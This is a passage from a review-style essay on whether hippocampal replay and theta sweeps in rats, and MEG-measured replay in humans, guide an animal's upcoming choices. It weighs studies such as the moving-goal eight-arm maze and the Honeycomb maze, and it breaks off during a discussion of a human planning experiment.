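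A task that rewards two goals in turn avoids part of the problem, since neither goal is the only well-rewarded place. *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* reports that in such a task, replays at the start represented the path to the next goal more strongly than the path to the previous one on trials where the rats alternated correctly. But the next goal was always the opposite of the last, so a tendency to replay whichever path the rat had not just taken would give the same result.

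A cleaner test needs a place where the rat has repeatedly found reward but that it now has reason to avoid. To create such places, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, moved the rewarded location several times within a session.

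## Does replay predict the animal's next choice?

How replay should relate to a rat's next choice depends on what replay does, and researchers have proposed at least three functions for it.

The simplest hypothesis is that replay shows the path the rat has chosen. If so, the next arm the rat enters should usually be the one it replayed, and before a mistake it should replay the wrong arm, or at least replay the right one less.

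Alternatively, replay may present the options while another part of the brain compares them and decides. A rat at a fork might replay both branches, so no single replay would predict its choice. But the rat should normally have replayed the branch it enters, and its choices should be worse when replay is poor or missing.

Replay may also help the rat avoid a path, in which case the rat should be less likely to enter an arm it has just replayed.

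Together, the three ideas can explain almost any single result. But if replay guides the choice in any of these ways, a rat's choices should differ between trials with a particular replay and trials without it.

### Results that link replay to choice

Singer, Carr and colleagues (2013), in *Hippocampal SWR Activity Predicts Correct Decisions during the Initial Learning of an Alternation Task*, recorded sharp-wave ripples (SWRs) in five rats on a W-shaped track. The rats earned a reward for visiting the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right and so on. A rat in the centre arm therefore had to remember which outer arm it had visited last and go to the other one. During ripples at the centre well, Singer and colleagues measured how many pairs of place cells fired together, which shows how coordinated the activity was but not which path it represented.

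While the rats were learning the task, more pairs of cells fired together before correct choices than before errors. A simple statistical model based on the proportion of active pairs predicted whether the coming choice would be correct with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based only on the previous trial were 56% accurate, because the rats tended to choose correctly after a mistake. Once the rats had mastered the task, the difference in paired firing largely disappeared.

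The prediction model's 60% is a better guide to the size of the effect than the cell-pair counts, because the model used equal numbers of correct choices and errors. Of 778 cell pairs, 605 never fired together before an error and only 27 never did so before a correct choice, which makes the effect look much larger. But those sessions included 140 correct choices and only 39 errors, so each pair had far fewer chances to fire together before an error.

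Singer and colleagues also decoded the paths in 70 ripples that came before correct choices and represented places beyond the fork. The correct arm and the wrong arm appeared about equally often, except in the sessions when the rats first did very well on a second track. We would expect a roughly equal split if replay presents the options. However, a rat may be more attentive on some trials than others, and attention could improve both its replay and its choices.

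Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay*, found a link between choices and the content of replay. Eight rats ran laps on a six-metre Z-shaped track. They stopped for food at the corners and had to turn correctly at each one to be fed at the next. The researchers called the first and last five seconds of each stop "engaged" and the time in between "disengaged". Of the 149 engaged replays, 61% matched the rat's direction of travel on that lap and 76% ran forward, compared with 51% and 53% of the 364 disengaged replays.

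Disengaged replays also tended to depict more distant parts of the track. Cells in the entorhinal cortex, which receives output from the hippocampus, took part in these replays but not in engaged ones. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus switches between planning and consolidation within a single pause. Before wrong turns, the rats did not show the engaged pattern, and the content of their replay predicted the errors.

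The engaged pattern is weaker evidence of planning than the errors are. It was the same just after arrival as just before departure, although a rat about to leave has more use for the next path. Replays of paths ahead of the rat were no more common in engaged periods (63%) than in disengaged ones (68%). A replay can also match the direction of the lap without matching the rat's next turn.

The kind of memory a task requires seems to matter too. Xu, Baracskay and colleagues (2019), in *Assembly responses of hippocampal CA1 place cells predict learned behavior*, recorded rats in a maze with eight arms around a centre. In some tasks the rats needed reference memory, which here means lasting knowledge of which arms hold food. Replay at the centre then favoured the arm the rat was about to enter. In another task they needed only working memory, a short-term record of recent visits, and replay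 favoured the arm they had visited last. The rats were choosing an arm in both cases, so replay does not show the chosen path whenever a rat makes a choice. (In the working-memory task, a reminder of the last arm might still help the rat avoid it.)

Zheng, Hwaun and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials in a spatial memory task*, trained four rats to run around a circular track and stop at a rewarded location, which stayed the same for a whole session. A marker showed the location on the first run of each trial. Thirty seconds later, the rat ran again without the marker and had to stop in the same place from memory. During rest periods on correct trials, replay became biased towards paths that ended at the rewarded location, but on error trials it did not. Place cell sequences during running also covered shorter stretches of track before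 errors, though this difference accounted for only about half a percent of the variation.

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps animals use memories to make decisions. According to Gillespie and colleagues, this work found that hippocampal replay before a memory-based choice did not predict which path the rat would take. But the two areas were more closely coordinated when the replay depicted the path the rat was about to take than when it depicted the alternative. This is roughly what we would expect if the hippocampus supplies options and the prefrontal cortex picks one.

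The effect could also appear if the rat had already made its choice. Prefrontal activity in a rat that has settled on the left arm may fit a replay of that arm better. The effect appeared only after the rats had fully learned the task, when they averaged well under one replay per trial, so on many trials there was no replay for the prefrontal cortex to select.

### Replay of a place to avoid

The main evidence for replay as a warning comes from an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2017). *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* describes and models it. Rats first explored a straight track that was light in one half and dark in the other. The next day they started in the light half and received two mild foot shocks when they entered a shock zone. When they were free to explore again, they tended to stay in the light. At the boundary with the dark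 half, their place cells replayed the path ahead into the shock zone. According to Pfeiffer, this happened just before they turned back.

Remembering the shock gives a rat a reason to turn round, so the replay could well be part of how it decides. But because a shock is memorable, we would also expect a system that only stored memories to replay it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and Cheng, 2023) explains replay into the shock zone by the animal's earlier experience of the place, without involving a decision.

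A task with a choice between safe and shock arms gave less support to the idea that replay serves as a warning. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, most replays in four rats occurred at the main reward site, where the rats had to wait for ten seconds between trials, and they favoured neither kind of arm. Only two rats produced any replays just before the choice arms. One replayed a shock arm twice and then chose the safe arm. The other produced six replays, including two pairs in which a shock arm came first and a safe arm second. All six came on trials when the rat had no choice of arm, so the pairs are weak evidence of deliberation, even though they resemble it. Eight replays are also too few to show whether replay influences the choice.

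### Eight arms and a moving goal

Gillespie and colleagues designed a task that gave rats a reason and an opportunity to plan. Eight arms led out of a central box. The rat began each trial by drinking a little milk at a home port in the box. It then had to hold its nose in whichever of two central ports lit up, for an unpredictable 2 to 20 seconds, before it received a little more. Then lights came on at the ends of all eight arms, and the rat could visit one. Only one arm, the goal, supplied milk, and it gave three times as much as each port in the box. Because the central port varied at random, the rat could not reach the goal by repeating a fixed series of movements.

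In the search phase, the rat tried different arms until it found the goal. In the repeat phase, it could return to the goal for more rewards until it had collected a set number, between 4 and 15. The goal then moved without any signal, so the rat discovered the change only when it arrived and found no reward.

Gillespie and colleagues labelled the arms by their role on each trial. The past arm was the one the rat had just visited, and the future arm was the one it would visit next. The current goal was the arm that supplied milk at the time, and the previous goal was the arm that had supplied it before the goal last moved. On many search trials the past arm, the future arm and the previous goal were three different arms, so the researchers could distinguish replay of a previously rewarded arm from replay of the rat's next destination.

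They decoded the ripples of four rats with the state-space method that Denovellis and colleagues used. The method's movement rule can affect its output, so they also tried a plain Bayesian decoder, and their main results did not change. Depending on the rat, 35% to 47% of ripples contained remote events, which represented a part of the maze the rat was not in.

If the rats had replayed all eight arms equally before choosing, each arm would have accounted for 12.5% of the remote events. On search trials, the previous goal accounted for about 20%, even though it was neither the arm the rats had just visited nor the one they visited next. The arm they had just visited accounted for well under 12.5%. The arm they visited next accounted for slightly more than 12.5% in two rats, but not reliably more in the other two. The pattern was much the same in the repeat phase, when the rats knew where to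 go.

An arm can have several roles at once, so Gillespie and colleagues also estimated the effect of each role separately, using a model of this form:

log(expected replays of an arm) = b₀ + b₁ × past + b₂ × future + b₃ × current goal + b₄ × previous goal

Each role is coded as 1 if the arm has it and 0 if not. The model predicts the logarithm of the replay rate, so each role multiplies the rate by some factor. For the previous goal, that factor is e^(b₄), which was about two on search trials. The future arm had a small positive effect that was reliable in three of the four rats.

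Replay could still influence individual choices without affecting averages like these. The researchers therefore compared repeat trials on which the rat went to the goal with those on which it went elsewhere. Two rats replayed the future arm about equally often before correct choices and errors, and the other two replayed it more before errors. Three rats showed no consistent difference in how often they replayed the current goal, and the fourth again replayed it more before errors. A model given the replay counts for all four roles classified trials as correct or wrong at close to chance. The researchers also found no link when they considered only replays that ran outward from the box, or only the last replay before the choice.

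Replay of the previous goal was no more or less likely before a visit to that arm than before a visit to any other, so it did not serve as a warning to avoid the arm. The rats stopped preferring the old goal within a few trials of the reward moving, but replay of it peaked several trials after the move and stayed high while the rats found and used at least two more goals. If this replay had been guiding the rats toward or away from the old goal, their visits should have changed along with it.

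If replay serves planning, replay of the current goal should attract the rat to that arm, and replay of the previous goal should put it off. Gillespie and colleagues found neither effect. Averaging over many replays could hide an influence on choice if some replays attract the rat to a path and others put it off, as in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, but the expected direction is clear for these two arms.

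They concluded that replay maintains memories of places that have reliably held reward or that the rat has not visited recently. When an arm had held no reward that day, the rats replayed it more often if they had not visited it for more than five trials than if they had visited it in the last one or two. This account also leaves a lot unexplained. How recently the rat had visited an arm accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variation in replay rate, and most remote events represented arms with none of the four roles.

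### Does reward history explain the earlier results?

Gillespie and colleagues' results support the suspicion that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed the home well because they had so often found reward there. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, replay of the current goal was consistently above baseline only after at least five rewards there, and Pfeiffer and Foster's rats would have received that many at the home well early in each day.

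Reward history might also explain why replay differs before errors. Xu and colleagues' rats replayed the next arm before correct choices but not before errors. Gillespie and colleagues note that these errors seem to have come mainly while the rats were learning the day's reward locations. Those locations had not yet supplied many rewards, so there was less reason to replay them. The same may be true of Zheng and colleagues' rats, which learned the location within the first few trials and so probably made many of their errors early.

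The explanation fits Singer and colleagues' result less well. They analysed only pauses after a rewarded run to the centre, so the rat had just received the same reward before correct choices and errors. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that replay during learning builds knowledge that the rat later uses to plan. As this knowledge improves, replay could become more closely related to the next choice without directing it. That is possible, but it makes the storage account hard to distinguish from one in which rats plan while learning and rely on habit afterwards.

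Gillespie and colleagues' rats had about three weeks of training before the electrodes were implanted. If replay helps with choices only while a task is new, their recordings began too late to show it. But the goal kept moving, so the rats had to learn something new in every session, and a fixed habit would not have led them to the correct arm.

A more serious concern is that the task may have required a good memory but very little planning. Every arm was a short run from the box. In the repeat phase, a rat could return to where it remembered last finding milk without comparing possible outcomes. In the search phase, it did not know what the untried arms held. Replay might matter more when a rat has to work out a route, as rats did around the barriers in Widloski and Foster's experiment.

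Most of the ripples also occurred while the rats were drinking. Replay during drinking may relate more to the milk than to the next arm, and the rats may have chosen an arm later, when the lights came on and they were free to go. This limits what the negative result shows about planning in general, but it does not strengthen the positive results, because Singer and colleagues also recorded ripples at a reward well, and Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' rats were stopping for food.

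Other brain areas may respond only to useful replays. Gillespie and colleagues say they know of no evidence for such a filter, although the prefrontal coordination that Shin and colleagues found is a possible candidate. Even a perfect filter would often have had no replay of the future arm to select, because the rats replayed that arm less than once per trial on average, and on many trials not at all.

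Carey and colleagues (2019) and Igata and colleagues (2021) also found no relationship between replay and the next path from trial to trial. Igata and colleagues' rats replayed an efficient new route well before they began to use it reliably. That delay is hard to explain as decision-time planning but is consistent with background planning, which is supposed to help with later choices.

### How much of the future is just avoidance of the past?

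Mallory and colleagues found that for three seconds after a rat stops, replay tends to avoid the path the rat just took, which could also be mistaken for prediction. They also found that successive replays in a chain avoid repeating one another. Later in the pause, replay of past experience predominated, and this required input from the cortex. Replay in the same rat can therefore seem to represent the future or the past, depending on when in the pause it is measured.

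Self-avoidance can predict the next choice better when there are fewer alternatives. Suppose that a rat replays arms at random but never the one it has just visited. If there are two arms and the rat has to alternate, every replay will show the correct next arm, so self-avoidance could account for perfect prediction without any foresight. If there are eight arms, excluding one raises each of the others' share of replays only from 12.5% to 14.3%, so self-avoidance could account for very little of the prediction.

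Alternation tasks are misleading in another way, because a rat that makes a mistake returns to the arm it has just visited. Self-avoiding replay, which avoids that arm, would show the other arm before both correct choices and errors. It would therefore match the rat's next path on every correct trial and on no error trial, and would seem to be wrong whenever the rat was, even though its content hadn't changed. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether replay switches to the just-visited arm before errors, and not only whether it matches what the rat does next.

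On one lap in *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences*, a rat started on the right-hand side, and its replay led to the left before a light, visible only from the junction, directed it to the right again. Takahashi took this to show that the rat expected to alternate from memory, but self-avoidance would produce the same replay. Self-avoidance would also favour replay into the shock zone in Wu and colleagues' experiment, since a rat arriving at the boundary had just crossed the light half.

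When a rat keeps returning to the same place, self-avoidance has the opposite effect and can hide prediction. On most of Gillespie and colleagues' repeat trials, the past arm, the future arm and the current goal were the same, so reduced replay of the rat's last destination may have offset any extra replay of its next one. The statistical model can separate these effects only on trials where the arms differ, which in the repeat phase happens mainly around errors. Search trials do not have this problem, and on those trials replay of the future arm increased only slightly.

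Zheng and colleagues' rats had to stop where they had stopped half a minute earlier, and before correct runs they replayed paths to that same place, so self-avoidance cannot explain the result. Gillespie and colleagues' rats under-replayed arms they had visited a trial or two before. Three seconds of fatigue is too brief to explain this, so something slower must also reduce replay of recently visited places.

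### Marginal evidence, and where else to look

In *Awake replay*, van der Meer and Bendor find the evidence for a role in decision-making marginal, and they propose two other functions for awake replay. It would let an animal learn from experiences it is not having at the time, which would improve its later behaviour, and it would tag certain memories for priority during the next sleep.

The 2018 review by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues was more favourable to planning, but it appeared before the experiments by Xu, Shin, Gillespie and their colleagues. Some researchers still argue for planning. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* argues that forward replays in Widloski and Foster's rats resemble the imagined runs that an artificial agent makes before it acts. As a control, it uses runs to wells whose locations the rats could not have predicted.

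The evidence that replay shows the chosen path is marginal. The case that replay presents options is a little stronger, because the best evidence for it comes from rats still learning a task, while the best evidence against it comes from rats that had already learned one. An experiment with moving goals in untrained rats would be a fairer test. There is also evidence beyond recordings. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (2024) reports that interrupting ripples left rats' memory for new locations intact within a trial or session, which is hard to reconcile with a role in the immediate choice.

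Gillespie and colleagues suggest that replay strengthens and updates the memories a rat needs for planning. The rat would use those memories later, possibly during the theta sequences that occur while it is moving.

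## Do theta sequences guide choices while the animal moves?

Theta sequences are a separate candidate for decision-time planning because they occur while the rat is moving, even when it is only shuffling about at a junction. Even Gillespie and colleagues allow that these sequences might play a part in planning. They are also much more frequent than replays. A rat that spends two seconds at a junction goes through about 16 theta cycles, each of which can contain a sequence. Zheng and colleagues found that sequences covered less of the track before errors, which also hints at a link with choice.

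### Looking down both arms

A rat at a junction often pauses and turns its head towards one arm and then the other. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to be trying out the arms without entering them. In 2007, Johnson and Redish reported that the decoded position at such a choice point ran ahead of the rat, down one arm and then down the other. Drieu and Zugaro treat these theta sequences, often called sweeps, as part of the rat's deliberation.

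Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, measured how far ahead the sweeps reached as rats ran around a circular track. The sweeps extended further when a rat was heading to a more distant reward site, so they varied with its chosen destination before it got there. But a circular track has no forks, and the length of a sweep doesn't show which of two routes a rat prefers.

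Kay and colleagues (2020) found that as rats approached a fork, the sweeps alternated regularly, running towards the left arm in one theta cycle and the right arm in the next. They switched about eight times a second and did not predict which arm the rat would enter. This fits the idea that the hippocampus represents the options and another brain area chooses between them. It also fits a mechanism that switches from side to side whether or not the rat has any options.

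### Scanning by default

There is good evidence for such a mechanism. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025), Vollan, Gardner and colleagues recorded 16 rats as they searched an open box for scattered crumbs, with no fork ahead of them. Most of the recordings came from the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, and from the neighbouring parasubiculum. The decoded position swept out from the rat about 24° to one side of its head direction, then to the other side by about the same angle on the next theta cycle. The direction alternated in 80% of sets of three successive sweeps, compared with 61% in shuffled data. Hippocampal place cells showed the same pattern about 20 ms later.

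The sweeps also went to places the rats could not visit. They extended over the edges of raised tracks into empty space and through the walls of the open box. They kept alternating from side to side in darkness, in a new room and during REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues simulated an agent that aimed each sweep where it would overlap least with earlier ones. When the agent moved in a straight line, its sweeps settled into alternating about 33° to either side. Alternation may therefore be an efficient way to cover nearby space. The researchers point out that sweeps used for planning should be related to where the rat went next, and that these were too stereotyped to fit that pattern.

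A scan of this kind could look like deliberation because of how decoding works. The decoder can usually return only places the rat has visited. If a rat is running up the stem of a T-maze and a sweep points 20° to the left, the sweep crosses empty space. The best match on the track may be the left arm, so the decoded path goes up the stem and into that arm. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated straight sweeps that ignored the shape of the maze, and the decoded path alternated between the two arms.

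They then analysed one rat from Vollan and colleagues' experiments, recorded in both regions as it ran on an M-shaped maze. Its hippocampal sweeps alternated at the fork, as in Kay and colleagues' study. They also alternated on the way back, when the task always required a turn into the centre arm, and at corners with only one way to go. At all these places, direction-tuned entorhinal cells fired shortly before the matching place cells. This result strongly challenges the interpretation of the alternation as a comparison of options, although it comes from a single animal.

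The default scan may also explain part of Johnson and Redish's result. The scan is centred on the direction of the head, so a rat that turns to look down the left arm should produce more sweeps to the left, whether or not it is considering going there.

Nakano and colleagues propose an F-shaped maze as a test, with both arms on the same side of the stem. If the sweeps still alternate between the arms, a simple left-right scan can't explain them. They also acknowledge that such a scan would not easily explain recordings by Comrie and colleagues, in which theta activity represented remote places and changed with the task's rules and rewards.

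### A maze that separates goal from movement

On most mazes, a rat faces its goal and runs towards it, so a sweep in that direction could reflect the direction of the goal, the movement or the head. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu and colleagues separated the three with recordings from the Honeycomb maze, which is two metres across and made of 61 hexagonal platforms that the experimenters can raise and lower individually. The rat waits on one raised platform for about ten seconds. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, at least one of them closer to the goal, and the rat steps onto one and waits again. It has to zigzag to the goal, and it often turns around on the spot while it waits.

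The five rats had trained until they performed close to their best, and each supplied about 105 place cells. The researchers decoded 137,651 sweeps and measured how tightly they clustered around a given direction, using

R = √[(Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)²] / N

where θᵢ is the angle between sweep i and the direction in question, and N is the number of sweeps. R is 1 if every sweep has the same angle and close to 0 if the angles are spread evenly. It was highest for the direction of the goal, lower for the direction of movement and lowest for the direction of the head. When a rat moved away from the goal, the sweeps tended to run backwards, over the rat and towards the goal behind it.

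Yu and colleagues also found that, in the last five seconds of each wait, sweeps pointed to the goal more consistently before correct choices (24,200 sweeps) than before wrong ones (7,938 sweeps). They corrected for distance because, far from the goal, the rats made more mistakes but the sweeps clustered more tightly around the goal's direction. Two methods of correction gave the same result, with one-sided p-values of 0.03 and 0.01 across the five rats.

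However, the rat could not have been using these sweeps to compare its next moves, because the two platforms had not yet risen and it did not know what its options would be. The direction of the sweeps also did not correlate with the direction in which the rat moved or faced, before or afterwards. The sweeps therefore look more like a bearing to the goal than a route. Once the platforms rise, a rat that knows the direction of the goal can usually choose well by taking the platform closer to that direction, without working out the later steps.

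The link between sweeps and choices may not mean that sweeps guide choices. As with replay, a more attentive rat might have both better sweeps and better choices. The sweeps also became more goal-directed over a session, but the rats' performance did not significantly improve. They had room to improve, since about a quarter of the sweeps in the comparison came before mistakes.

Four of the five rats later learned a new goal. The fifth kept going to the old one, and the researchers excluded it. The four rats' sweeps then pointed more towards the new goal than the old one, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found that replay favoured the previous goal. This result supports the view that sweeps represent what the rat now wants. But the training for the switch included visits to the old goal without food, so the old location was no longer the goal and had also lost some of its association with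 reward.

Yu and colleagues also found 537 candidate replay events that occurred while a rat was at least 50 cm from the goal. These tended to run towards the goal, whichever way the rat's head was pointing. On the zigzag trials no rat had run straight to the goal, so the events were not copies of recent runs. The researchers suggest that replay joins several theta sweeps into a longer path, which would mean that replay partly reflects what the hippocampus represented during movement and not just where the rat went. They did not report whether replay differed before correct and wrong choices, so the result is further evidence that replay leads to goals, but not that it guides the next step. As in Pfeiffer and Foster's task, the goal was also where the rat found food.

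### Opposite results from the same recordings

Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings have given conflicting answers about theta sweeps. Pfeiffer (2022), in *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, reanalysed all eight sessions and found that sweeps followed the rat's movement more than the direction of the home well. Yu and colleagues reanalysed the same eight sessions and found that on trips home, the sweeps pointed to the home well more than in the direction of movement. The disagreement must therefore come from the analyses, which differed in several ways:

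| | Pfeiffer | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the home well | Within 25 cm | Any |
| Direction of movement | More than 30° but less than 180° away from the home well | Any |
| Minimum speed | 10 cm a second | 5 cm a second |
| Trials | 8 to 11 of each session | All, with trips home and foraging compared |
| Sweeps or theta cycles | 1,162 cycles | About 85,000 sweeps in total |
| Measure | Average decoded positions, aligned with either the movement or the home well | The direction of each sweep from its start to its end |

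Pfeiffer had a good reason to look only near the home well, since the sweeps in his analysis covered about 8 cm on average and could reach the well only when the rat was close. But a sweep can point towards a place without reaching it, and on the Honeycomb maze the sweeps clustered more tightly around the goal's direction when the rat was further away, so he may have looked where the effect was weakest. The data he selected also seem to include foraging, when the rat had no reason to go home and, in Yu and colleagues' analysis, the bias towards home was weaker.

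On the other hand, the rats often moved toward home over the whole session, and Pfeiffer's restriction to movement at least 30° away from the well strictly separates the direction of movement from the direction of home. Yu and colleagues use part of his decoding method but do not discuss his contrary result. Applying both measures to the same theta cycles, at several distances from home, would show which analytical choice matters.

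Even in Yu and colleagues' analysis, the effect in these recordings is small. They measured how closely each sweep matched a given direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random sweeps. By their model's estimates, the average cosine for the direction of the home well was about 0.16 on trips home and 0.07 during foraging. The average would be 0.16 if 16 sweeps in 100 pointed straight at home and the rest pointed in random directions. A brain area that used these sweeps to find the goal would have to combine many of them.

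Pfeiffer found that the sweeps advanced faster within each theta cycle as the rats learned, although they did not turn towards home. This change accompanied shorter paths to the home well but not to the random wells. He found clearer signs of the goal in ripples. During the first four trials, some ripples jumped to the home well without tracing a path there. Smooth replays started to favour home only around the seventh or eighth trial, by which time the rats had already reached their best performance.

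This order of events does not fit well with the idea that rats first find their way home by replaying the route. The earlier, jumping ripples might still have helped. During the learning trials, rats returned home sooner after ripples that represented home than after ripples that did not, but there were only 10 ripples of the first kind and 27 of the second. Pfeiffer suggests that ripples activate a memory of the goal in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, before the rat sets off. The orbitofrontal cortex would then keep that memory active during the run, so theta sweeps would not have to represent the goal.

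### From a goal to a route

Three studies published in the summer of 2026, including Yu and colleagues', suggest that sweeps scan by default and turn to a target when the rat has one. *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats chased food hanging from a string, reported by Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues in *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*. The left-right sweeps narrowed towards the food, even when it was out of reach. When a rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned towards it before the rat did. Edvard Moser, who worked on the study, compares this to attention. A rat doesn't need a remembered map or a planned route to chase a moving target it can see, so sweeps towards a target are not in themselves evidence of either.

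The remaining study, *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, found both kinds of sweep in rats that were looking for water at remembered places. The goal-directed sweeps predicted the rats' upcoming paths and were coordinated with activity in the prefrontal cortex. Sweeps did not predict movement in the Honeycomb maze, but that maze separates the direction of the goal from the direction of the rat's next movement. When a rat can run more or less straight to a goal, the two directions are the same, so a sweep that gave only the goal's bearing would also predict the rat's path.

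Yu and colleagues' model shows how one circuit could produce both kinds of sweep. It extends *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation*, in which firing-rate adaptation makes the sweeps swing from side to side. Adding an input for the direction of the goal makes the sweeps point there instead. The researchers supply this input themselves in the simulation, and they suggest that in a real brain it might come from the retrosplenial or prefrontal cortex. If so, the rat has already settled on a goal before the sweep begins, so the sweep could help the rat get there but would not be how it chose the goal.

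Redish told Mesa that goal-directed sweeps are probably a planning signal, and Moser called them a short-distance planning mechanism whose connection to longer plans is unknown. Experiments that disrupt theta timing, such as Joshi, Comrie and colleagues' *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* (2026), can test whether the rat uses the sweeps. Placing a barrier between the rat and the goal would help to show whether a sweep represents only the goal's direction or a route to it. A sweep that represents only direction should run straight through the barrier, while one that represents a route should bend around it, as most of the replays did in Widloski and Foster's experiment.

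## Do people replay possible paths before they choose?

Rats take days or weeks to learn a maze task, and by the time researchers record from them, the task may need little planning. People can follow instructions, so an experimenter can give them a new problem and record their brain activity before they answer. But researchers can rarely put electrodes in a human brain, so most human studies look for replay from outside the head.

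### Measuring sequences through the skull

Researchers usually study replay in people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses sensors around the head to measure the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. MEG can track changes over milliseconds, but each sensor picks up the combined activity of many cells.

Pictures usually take the place of locations. Before the task, a person sees each picture many times, and researchers train a classifier to recognise the pattern of activity about 200 ms after each one appears. During the task they apply the classifier while none of those pictures is on the screen, which gives a moment-by-moment estimate of how much the activity resembles each picture. They then test whether the resemblances come in a particular order. In the method described in *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans*, the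 test is a regression of roughly this form:

B(t) = a + b × A(t − Δ) + terms for the other pictures

A and B are the classifier's outputs for two pictures, and Δ is a time lag. If b is positive when Δ is 70 ms, signs of picture A tend to precede signs of picture B by 70 ms. Researchers average b over the transitions that occur in the task and compare this with the average over scrambled transitions. They call the result "sequenceness" and usually describe the sequences as replay.

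"Replay" has a looser meaning here than in rat studies. The score is an average over seconds of data, so a few clear sequences and many faint ones can produce the same number. The classifier is also trained on brain activity recorded while people look at, say, a frog, and much of that activity is visual. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses*, which used functional MRI, reports sequences in visual and sensorimotor cortex but no successful decoding of the pictures from the hippocampus. It leaves open whether the cortical replay depended on hippocampal replay.

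MEG may also miss much of the replay that occurs. Kern, Nagel and colleagues (*Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, 2026) looked for replay while people rested for eight minutes after learning a network of ten pictures, and found none. They then inserted artificial sequences into recordings made before anyone had seen the pictures. The method needed about 80 sequences a minute to pass the more lenient of two statistical thresholds and about 130 to pass the stricter one. Earlier simulations with wholly artificial data had made it look several times more sensitive.

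Some people with epilepsy have electrodes implanted in the hippocampus so that doctors can find the source of their seizures. These electrodes can directly detect ripples, which Chen, Stritzelberger and colleagues (2025) place at 80–120 Hz in *Hippocampal Ripples during Offline Periods Predict Human Motor Sequence Learning*. However, most of these electrodes are too large to separate the spikes of single cells. Kern and colleagues note that studies using large electrodes mainly show that a remembered item's activity pattern returns, or that activity changes around ripples, without showing that cells fired in sequence. Finer electrodes can record single neurons. In *Ripple-locked coactivity of stimulus-specific neurons and human associative memory*, neurons that represented different kinds of information fired together during ripples as patients recalled where an object belonged. This finding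 concerns memory for a location rather than the choice of a route to it.

### Two ways into the same path

Wimmer and colleagues designed a task in which planning would be more useful on some trials than on others. They analysed MEG recordings from 24 people who were choosing between two shapes. Each shape led to a fixed path of three pictures, which ended in a reward of 0 to 9 points that drifted over time. A second pair of shapes led to the same two paths. If a diamond had just led to a high reward and the next trial offered the other pair, the person had to work out which of the new shapes led to the same path. The task had two such "worlds", each with its own shapes and pictures, and trials switched between them unpredictably.

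A good reward made people about as likely to return to the same path whether they saw the same pair of shapes or the other one. During the 2.5 seconds before they could respond, people tended to replay the pictures on the two available paths in forward order, about 70 ms apart. Replaying a path of three pictures would therefore take about 140 ms, similar to the length of a replay in a rat.

These sequences were stronger when the starting pair had changed since the last trial in that world (regression coefficient 0.141, 95% interval 0.063 to 0.220). The coefficient measures a change in sequenceness, not the number of extra replays. Sequences from the other world did not change (coefficient −0.020). The increase was similar for the path the person then chose and the one they rejected, as we would expect if replay presents options for another process to compare.

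A single step up in replay whenever the starting pair changed fitted the data better than a steady rise with the time since that pair had last appeared. Wimmer and colleagues would have expected the steady rise if people were just retrieving a fading memory. But the task did not require people to run through the pictures. They only had to remember which path each shape led to and what reward that path had last given, and they had no further choices to make along the way. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may replay whole paths by default. If so, the extra replay might occur while people work out an answer but not help them reach it.

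The amount of replay is also puzzling. The experiment's 144 planning periods total six minutes, less than Kern and colleagues' rest period. If MEG were no more sensitive here than in their simulation, a typical planning period would have to contain about three replays. Gillespie and colleagues' rats replayed the arm they were about to visit less than once per trial on average. People may replay more than rats, or the MEG score may partly reflect something other than the brief events recorded in rats.

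In the last 3.5 seconds of the pause after people saw their reward, they instead replayed the pictures in backward order, about 40 ms apart. Backward replay of the world that was not in use was stronger when that world had come up less often in recent trials (coefficient 0.051, p = 0.014). A simpler comparison, between worlds seen on the previous trial and worlds seen longer ago, only just reached significance (p = 0.047). Gillespie and colleagues' rats also replayed neglected arms more. But in rat studies the neglected places have often also been less rewarding, whereas Wimmer and colleagues controlled for value.

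This replay might still help with later choices. When the next trial switched worlds, people followed their estimated rewards more consistently if they had replayed the new world strongly during the preceding pause. People whose replay depended more on how rarely they had seen a world also showed less forward replay before choosing (a correlation of −0.52). Keeping a memory fresh may reduce the need to replay it later, but a correlation across 24 people could have other explanations.

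### Planning after the outcome

An earlier experiment, reported by Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, found no replay before choices. Forty people moved around a hidden grid of eight pictures, each worth a known number of points. They could make one move on some trials and two on others. With two moves, it was often worth going to a low-value picture first to reach a high-value one. The researchers scored each person's flexibility as the proportion of moves that were best for the number of moves allowed, minus the proportion that would have been best if the other number had been allowed. The average was 0.21, but people varied widely. More flexible people also coped better when the rewards changed or pictures swapped places, and they drew more accurate maps afterwards.

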